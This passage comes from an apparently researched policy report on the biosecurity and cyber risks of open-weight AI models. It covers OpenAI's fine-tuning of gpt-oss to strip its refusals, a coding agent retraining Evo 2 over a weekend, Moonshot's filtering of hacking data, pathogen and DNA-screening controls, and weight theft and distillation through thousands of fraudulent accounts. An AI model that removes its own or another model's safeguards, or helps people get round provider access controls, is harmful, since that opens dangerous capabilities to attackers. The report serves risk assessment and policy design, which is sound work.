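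The retrained Evo 2 is not a serious threat, because specialist tools that are already public do better. But GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, is worried about how little expertise the retraining now requires. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to repeat the work of Black and colleagues using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attempt took a weekend and cost about $760. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused.

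The comparison with the original study, which took an expert several weeks, is not quite fair, because another team had since published training code that the agent could use and Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models. The improvement on held-back viruses again fell short of statistical significance. Still, skill is one of the three things that tamper resistance measures, and coding agents reduce how much of it an attacker needs. Because the published weights will not change, a safeguard that would stop most people in 2025 may stop far fewer a few years later.

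Data may be harder to replace than skill. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could now cost as little as $50,000. The database of protein structures behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. They recommend protecting dangerous new datasets and offering powerful biological models through hosted, trusted access with know-your-customer checks. At a minimum, they want developers to test for biological risks before publishing weights. More than 100 researchers have endorsed such testing, but developers have done it for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

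### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before doing so, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests. This measures the published version, but an attacker would use a version with the refusals removed.

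OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training tools, and first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

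One test shows why the extra training was necessary. The published model scored zero on a set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After the extra training, it did better than human experts. The retrained model was still well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues first asked whether the retrained model reached "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests; on that one, it was ahead by a single point. In outside tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3.

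The other question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model in the biology tests, but usually by a small margin. The comparison was also somewhat biased toward finding added risk, because the researchers had not given the other open models the same malicious training. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High capability, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

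OpenAI had also filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. They found no clear difference between the two in biology. A model can apparently learn much the same things from half as many examples, so reducing the training material on a subject protects much less than removing it, which is what O'Brien and colleagues did.

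### Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, faced a similar decision in October 2026 with a far more capable model, K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3, its earlier open-weight model, with much more training. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot made the model available on its own service on 23 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November.

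Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during extra training, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding work.

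Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had three attempts at each task, which was to exploit a real, recently disclosed flaw in widely used software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

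The effect was probably modest for two reasons. First, Moonshot began with a finished model and filtered only its later training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 already knew. K3 itself had done significantly worse than the newest leading models in a preliminary cybersecurity assessment by the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Second, hacking overlaps heavily with programming. Knowing how software works helps in understanding how it breaks, and a filter cannot remove that knowledge without making the model worse at its main job. Hazardous biology is easier to separate from other knowledge.

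*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Moonshot did not want its downloadable models to push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability any further. Moonshot did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders, for example by letting small teams check old software that security experts rarely look at.

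By this standard the cuts made a real difference, because they left K3.1 Pro weaker at exploiting flaws than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been the stronger model. But someone who put the security exercises back would need to recover only about five percentage points to overtake DeepSeek's model. Maier's account mentions no test of how easily an attacker could do that, a question OpenAI tried to answer in its test of gpt-oss.

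### Judging a model without its safeguards

OpenAI and Moonshot used different methods, but neither relied on refusals to justify publishing its weights. Both assessed how capable their model would be without refusals, and whether those capabilities would add much to what people could already do. FAR.AI's "evil twin" rule is similar, and although it can overstate the risk of a hosted model, it does not overstate the risk of published weights.

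Applying the rule to a model trained on filtered data takes more judgement. A developer should assume that attackers can remove refusals completely, but they may not be able to restore everything the filter removed. A sensible test would give a skilled team a realistic budget and the best data an attacker could plausibly obtain, then measure how much they recover. If they recover nearly everything for $100, the developer should judge the model as though the data had never been filtered. If the missing data are truly scarce, the developer should give the filter some credit.

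Comparing each release only with the models already available lets dangerous ability grow in small steps. Suppose developers agree that a new open-weight model may score at most three points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases later, the best score could be 30 points higher, although no single release broke the rule. Moonshot compares its models with closed ones, so its limit rises whenever a leading company launches something better. A host can also withdraw a closed model, while an open one stays in circulation. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, does not rise with new releases. Developers need both kinds of limit, because a model can add little to what is already available and still be too dangerous to publish.

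Open release is acceptably safe without a host if the model stays below a fixed limit even after a serious attempt to make it dangerous. If a model exceeds that limit, none of the safeguards tested so far would justify publishing its weights. Models just below the limit are the difficult cases, because attackers' tools keep improving after release. OpenAI could repeat its test of gpt-oss every year with better training methods and newer coding agents, but if the model reached the High level in a later test, the company could not take the weights back.

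## What access control in biosecurity has achieved

AI companies began vetting customers and screening their requests fairly recently. Governments and laboratories have applied similar controls to dangerous biological material for about thirty years, so biosecurity has a longer record of how well they work. The United States licenses laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the buyer and the order. More recently, some researchers have proposed restricting the data used to train biological AI models.

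### How the United States licenses dangerous pathogens

The United States created its system in response to terrorist attacks. According to a history by the CDC, the national public health agency, an antiterrorism law passed in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, led to a scheme for registering laboratories and tracking dangerous agents. Congress passed two more laws after the attacks of autumn 2001, and the current Federal Select Agent Program dates from 2003. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme. "Select agents" are pathogens and toxins on an official list, such as ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Laboratories must register before they can legally work with these agents.

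A laboratory applies by naming the agents it wants, where it will use them, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. The FBI meanwhile searches official records on each person for anything that legally bars access, such as a conviction for a serious crime. Registrations and personal clearances normally last three years. A laboratory also needs approval to send an agent elsewhere or to change its plans. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments to registrations, 551 of which changed the description of a laboratory's work.

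These rules are much stricter than OpenAI's for GPT-Rosalind, its restricted biology model, where the government ID check covers only the person who submits the application. They also help keep approvals up to date, which most vetting doesn't, by requiring the laboratory to tell the government if a scientist's project changes direction.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with clearance in 2024, according to its annual report. It granted 4,210 approvals that year and refused 18 people. The clearance check finds only facts that are already in a database. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

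The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and records, and it notified the FBI of 14 security matters. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, taking 19 business days on average against a target of 30.

In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. A "release" means that a worker may have had contact with an agent or that the agent got past the first layer of containment. None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered organisations, such as clinical laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the 273. The laboratory recovered the material in one of the nine losses, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory.

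Since 2003, according to the programme, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public is known to have fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This is a good safety record, but it is weak evidence that the programme prevents deliberate attacks, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose that without any controls an attack using material from an American laboratory would happen once every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing none in t years is

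P = e^(−t/25)

which for the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 is about 41%. A clean record would be quite likely even if the programme had stopped nobody.

A better argument for the programme is that the government knows which laboratories have which pathogens and who has access to them. When a vial goes missing, somebody has to report it, and the FBI gets a list of people to interview. No government has comparable information about downloaded weights, and a company that hosts a model has such information only if it knows who its customers' staff are.

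The programme achieves this partly by being small. OpenAI has said that thousands of organisations trained models through its fine-tuning service. Inspecting 5,000 of them as often as the programme inspects laboratories would take about 4,300 visits a year. Approval can also take years. One laboratory that applied in 2019 was approved in 2024, and another that applied the same year withdrew while still waiting. A firm making software for poison-control centres could not wait five years for permission to fine-tune a model. Oversight this intensive suits a few hundred users of an exceptionally dangerous model but would be unworkable for ordinary fine-tuning.

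The programme also leaves out much of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the programme covers only certain agents, that no other federal law on laboratory safety and security has comparable penalties, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

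In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone, and it closed the case in February 2010. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 while the government was preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

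Part of that evidence was genetic. Investigators collected samples of the same strain from laboratories around the world, compared them with the spores in the letters, and traced the spores to a flask at Ivins's institute. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work. The committee agreed about the strain and found the genetic results consistent with the FBI's account, but its report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (National Research Council, 2011), calls the link to the flask "not as conclusive as stated". Some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility.

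The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) adds that the data did not rule out other sources. The committee did not examine the rest of the criminal case and took no view on anyone's guilt. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins.

If the FBI was right, the attacker already had every permission he needed, and checks on outsiders would have made no difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* reports that Ivins kept his clearance and his access to laboratories until November 2007. The FBI had asked him for a sample from the flask as early as 2002, and by April 2004 it believed that he had supplied one from somewhere else. (The National Academies committee thought the genetic evidence on this point, too, was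 weaker than the Justice Department had made out.)

A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, authorised by a federal judge, later reviewed Ivins's medical history. Lawfare reports that the panel found his long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. The panel had hindsight and hundreds of pages of sealed medical records, which the Justice Department obtained after his death. Its chairman had also consulted for the FBI on the case, according to CBS News, so the panel was not wholly independent. Still, some of the records dated from 1978, two years before Fort Detrick hired him, and the people deciding on his access either did not see the warning signs or did not act on them.

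The US government tightened its rules in 2012, eleven years after the anthrax letters. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* traces the change to a presidential order of July 2010, which called for standards of personal reliability. The resulting rule, in the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 Biennial Review and Republication* (2012), put the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse into a top tier. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. By the end of 2024, these requirements applied to 119 of the 230 registered organisations.

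The select agent rules are based on the assumption that people who already have access need closer attention when that access is more dangerous, and the Ivins case is a good reason to think so. OpenAI rightly requires applicants for GPT-Rosalind to have controls against misuse by their own staff, but it monitors customers at its most trusted level less strictly than those at lower levels.

### Checking DNA orders

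For decades, biologists have been able to order DNA with a particular sequence by sending a file to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Some laboratories now make it themselves with benchtop machines. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

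A careful DNA synthesis company verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order, and it uses software to check the sequence for matches with known hazards. The checks work best together, because a vaccine laboratory may have an excellent reason to order a sequence that would be alarming from an unknown buyer. The company could not distinguish these cases by the name or the sequence alone. Providers of hosted fine-tuning face the same problem when they find worrying material in a customer's training data.

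For most of its history this system has had no real enforcer. American policy has moved back and forth between advice and obligation, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* recount:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Published voluntary guidance |
| 2023 | Revised the guidance, and ordered that screening become a condition of research funding |
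| April 2024 | Published a framework setting out that condition |
| May 2025 | Ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
| November 2026 | Published the replacement |

The replacement took 549 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask whether a new framework existed.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes the policy that finally appeared on 5 November. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

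Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 broadly welcomed the policy but had several criticisms. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology would get the money for its large share of the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the policy binds only researchers with federal funding, and hoped that suppliers would respond by screening everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not apply outside the United States and covers only new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require it.

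Congress could extend the rule to private buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suitable legislative text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal requirement. Hopkins also suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. A common standard for AI hosts could spread the same way if large governments bought only from hosts that met it.

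Screening varies widely between firms, and tests have found providers shipping orders they should have stopped. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, attributes these problems to earlier rules that let providers vouch for their own compliance. It recommends outside audits and realistic tests of customer and sequence checks. AI companies also largely vouch for themselves now, and nothing in the history of DNA screening suggests that this is enough.

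In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets are ambitious, but even if they are met, up to 20% of companies could still skip a check, and refusing a suspicious buyer achieves little if one of those companies takes the order.

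Sentinel Bio also wants published policies to be vague enough that a criminal cannot easily tell which provider might let an order through. OpenAI and Microsoft do nearly the opposite when they tell a fine-tuning customer which categories of harm caused a job to fail. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out which companies are careless. A sensible compromise might be to tell customers roughly what went wrong, keep the thresholds private, and give an independent auditor the full results.

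### A flaw in the screening software, and the repair

The closest biological precedent for provider-side patching was published in *Science* in October 2025. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, reported that DNA companies' screening software could not reliably recognise some potentially dangerous designs made with AI. Before publishing, they took the problem to the people who make and use the software and worked with them on a fix that providers could install.

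After the fix, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that the researchers judged most likely to work. The remaining 3% still matters, but an attacker would not know in advance which designs would get through or which of those would work. The researchers judged the designs using computers, so the 97% figure measures how well the software recognises predicted hazards.

Other scientists needed enough detail to check the work, but some of that detail could have helped an attacker. The researchers therefore published the findings openly and left the sensitive data and code with an independent biosecurity organisation, which vets the people who request them and grants access according to how sensitive the material is. AI companies could use the same kind of trusted access for reports of defeated safeguards.

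The patches to biosecurity screening tools have held up reasonably well so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave four recently patched tools a harder test. Two performed robustly without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US framework. The other two improved after their makers upgraded them. Horvitz still thinks new approaches to screening are urgent because AI design tools keep improving.

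The repair was practical because the software belonged to a few organisations willing to cooperate and ran under the providers' control. An update protected all of a provider's later orders, whatever its customers did. Anthropic had the same advantage when it retrained the classifier in front of Fable 5.

The providers patched a checkpoint, the screening of DNA orders, and the AI design tools stayed as they were. The researchers had used open-source tools, which anyone could still download after the fix. The patch worked anyway, because a design made with an open model has to pass through the same DNA company as one made with a hosted model. Where a good checkpoint of this kind exists, publishing a model's weights is less dangerous than it would otherwise be, and hosting adds less protection. But some companies do not screen orders, and there is no such benefit when an order goes to one of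 them. Many harms have no such checkpoint. Someone who uses a model to write an attack on a computer network, for example, does not have to order anything from a supplier.

### Restricting the data

Because fine-tuning on public data can easily undo the effect of filtering a biological model's training data, the obvious response is to keep the most dangerous data from becoming public. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes what such controls might look like.

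They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data would help an AI model learn something dangerous:

| Level | Kind of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on what certain animal viruses can do, such as which species they infect | Verified identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
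| 3 | Data on the harmful properties of viruses that infect humans | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before access, with the closest monitoring |

The secure settings at Levels 3 and 4 are "trusted research environments", where scientists analyse data without downloading them. An approved researcher sends a program to the machine that holds the data, the program runs there, and the researcher gets back only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already work this way with health records.

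Hosted fine-tuning works in much the same way, but controls access to weights instead of data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking away the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, because a model can memorise its training data. Under that rule, a service like OpenAI's could qualify because it keeps the fine-tuned model, but Tinker could not because it lets customers download what they have trained.

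Unlike the others, the rule is still a proposal, so it has no record with pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write and oversee it. They point out that secure research environments for health data have supported useful work by many scientists, but not the training of large AI models, which would need far more computing power inside those environments. Small laboratories could not pay for that without public money.

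Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal also draws on problems with access control elsewhere. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want clear definitions, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Their rules would cover everybody, including private companies, and would stop applying to any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. Most of these measures would also improve the vetting of AI customers.

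If the plan worked, it would strengthen the case for open weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that publishing a model is less worrying if the data needed for harmful fine-tuning are controlled. That seems right for data that are hard to produce. But the plan covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It also relies on their expectation that measurements of what viruses do will be more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, yet they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can learn most of what they need from sequences, restricting other data will achieve much less.

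### How far the comparison holds

All these systems rely on the controlled item having few sources. This is true of select agents, which 230 organisations hold, and fairly true of the most capable hosted AI models, which come from a handful of companies. It is much less true of AI in general. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

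Insiders are a problem in both fields. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which also makes safeguards inside a model less effective. The experience with select agents suggests that companies should keep checking approved customers and their own employees for as long as they have access, and that they should start before a disaster happens.

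The comparison between biological agents and model weights is weakest once either has gotten out. A laboratory that leaves the Select Agent Program has to prove that it destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory, and inspectors can check its freezers. A company that had published a model's weights could delete its own copy, but it could never prove that nobody else had one. Copying weights also costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. People can multiply an organism too, but they need a laboratory, supplies and time, and they put themselves at risk.

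A person who misuses biology also has to do physical work after the work on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of language models from mid-2025. The models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although novices with a model got modestly further. In a 2026 study of biology tasks on a computer, by contrast, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Practical skill was evidently still a barrier when AI had already made the computer work much easier.

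How long this barrier will last is disputed. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, people overstate the importance of hands-on skill. Laboratory robots are taking over more of the work, and the novices in the randomised study used models that are now well over a year old. For now, however, a biological attacker who gets past an AI company's safeguards still needs materials, equipment and competence, and other people may notice the attempt to acquire any of these. Someone who wants to break into computers may need nothing further from anyone, so preventing misuse in that field depends more on the AI company's own controls.

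Perfect copying also makes it harder to find out who was responsible. Small mutations in the anthrax spores led investigators towards one flask, but after 600,000 hours of work they still could not establish the spores' origin from the science alone. All copies of a published weights file are identical. If somebody misuses a hosted model, the provider may have an account name, a payment record and a log of every request, which would give investigators a better starting point than the FBI had in 2001.

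## How restricted models and capabilities leak

A provider's account names, payment records and request logs help investigators only while a model's abilities stay on the provider's servers. Those abilities can become available elsewhere in four ways. Someone can steal the weights, or an employee or approved recipient can pass them on. A competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). Another developer can also reach the same abilities independently.

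| Route | What gets out | Who could do it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The whole model | Skilled criminals, intelligence services | Computer security |
| Leak by an insider or licensed recipient | The whole model | Anyone the developer trusts with the file | Trusting fewer people with it |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, but not its weights | A company that can pay for many accounts and train a model of its own | Identity checks, monitoring, and limits on what answers reveal |
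| Independent development | Nothing, but the ability is no longer exclusive | Any well-funded developer | None that the provider holds |

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the provider may not know the copy exists. But a thief has reasons to keep quiet about it, so the stolen model may reach only one group, whereas publication gives it to everyone. Running a very large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, so an intelligence service would be better placed to use one than a lone criminal.

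The size of a model's weight file offers little protection against theft. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another break-in, at a software company, suspected members of the same group went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Neither victim was an AI developer guarding its most valuable file, so these cases show only that thieves can move this much data.

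There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights, though a successful theft might never become public. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of breaking into American networks to extract AI models. But the memo calls these efforts distillation campaigns, and Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser who wrote it, said the resulting models lacked the full capabilities of the originals, which stolen weights would have provided. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies also concern requests sent to its model Claude, not stolen weights.

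A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a host can limit outgoing data tightly enough to slow a thief without disrupting customers. If the machines holding a terabyte of weights could send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying the file would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The same limit would allow more than 150,000 answers of a thousand words every hour, though a very large service would need to spread its traffic over many machines.

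### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, in government and in industry had to apply to download the weights, and Meta decided case by case whether to grant access. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within days, a programmer had written software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

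Meta asked websites to remove copies of the original LLaMA, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved. In July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Meta checked who the recipients were but could not control what they did with the file, and one recipient was enough to undo the restriction for everybody. The "gated downloads" that *MAIAM* would allow for its middle tier have the same weakness. A developer could put a hidden mark in each recipient's copy, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. This might deter leaks and help to trace one, but it would not undo a leak that had already happened.

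Hosting avoids most of this risk because customers never receive the weights. (Tinker's customers do download their fine-tuned models, but the base models are already public.) The host's staff still have access, though, and a trusted insider can be the attacker, as in the anthrax letters. The risk also grows when a second company hosts the model. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, so protecting them depends on the staff and security of both firms.

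Ten days after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca. They had used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example instructions and answers, for less than $500, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. Alpaca behaved much more like a helpful assistant than the original LLaMA. The researchers had copied some of the OpenAI model's behaviour without having its weights.

### How distillation copies an ability

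In its simplest form, distillation is fine-tuning on another model's answers. The developer collects questions, has a stronger model (the "teacher") answer them, and trains its own model (the "student") to give similar answers. If the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the student can learn from that too, which is why records of a model's reasoning are especially valuable.

The student learns only what the examples demonstrate. A set of coding problems with good solutions contains few refusals to learn from, and the classifiers and account checks that surrounded the teacher do not transfer to the student. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distilled models could help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training examples contained little about those subjects. It says this is because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. The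 company gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

Most of the industry uses distillation openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published smaller models that it had trained on answers from its own R1. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that his company also improves its own models this way, according to 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese account of the dispute. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

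### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies, including over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

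In June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger case. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that the letter accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate for Alibaba and added other companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
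|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. If this is right, a company can distil a model without opening an account with the model's provider.

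Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of those customers had uploaded confidential code and working passwords, which would have gone to an American company without the customers' knowledge.

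Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts, which works out to fewer than six requests per account per day, a volume that would not look odd. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, the average was about 850 a day, which is a lot for a person but not for an automated coding tool. A provider that judges accounts one at a time will therefore miss much of this activity, just as one that judges fine-tuning examples one at a time misses some harmful jobs.

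### How the accused companies and China replied

The companies have said very little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three firms named in February had responded by publication. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours, according to 林.

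China's government has been more forthcoming. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, gives the ministry's reply to American threats of sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations of distillation "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also said the accusers had ignored the short interval between American and Chinese releases. That argument is weak, since distillation would shorten the interval too.

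Those threats followed Kratsios's claim in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that some researchers saw no evidence for this and pointed to K3's technical innovations instead. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable 5, which was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, before it released K3 on 16 July. Anthropic's September report mostly describes Moonshot using Opus, an older line of Claude models. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude, but the claim about Fable 5 looks weak.

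Anthropic has an interest in the wider dispute because the accused companies sell cheaper competing products. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but outsiders cannot check records that it has not published. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning in September. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

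The critics have interests as well. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder." The expert formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months after the article.

Large-scale distillation probably took place. How much it helped is far less certain, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

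### What a host can do about distillation

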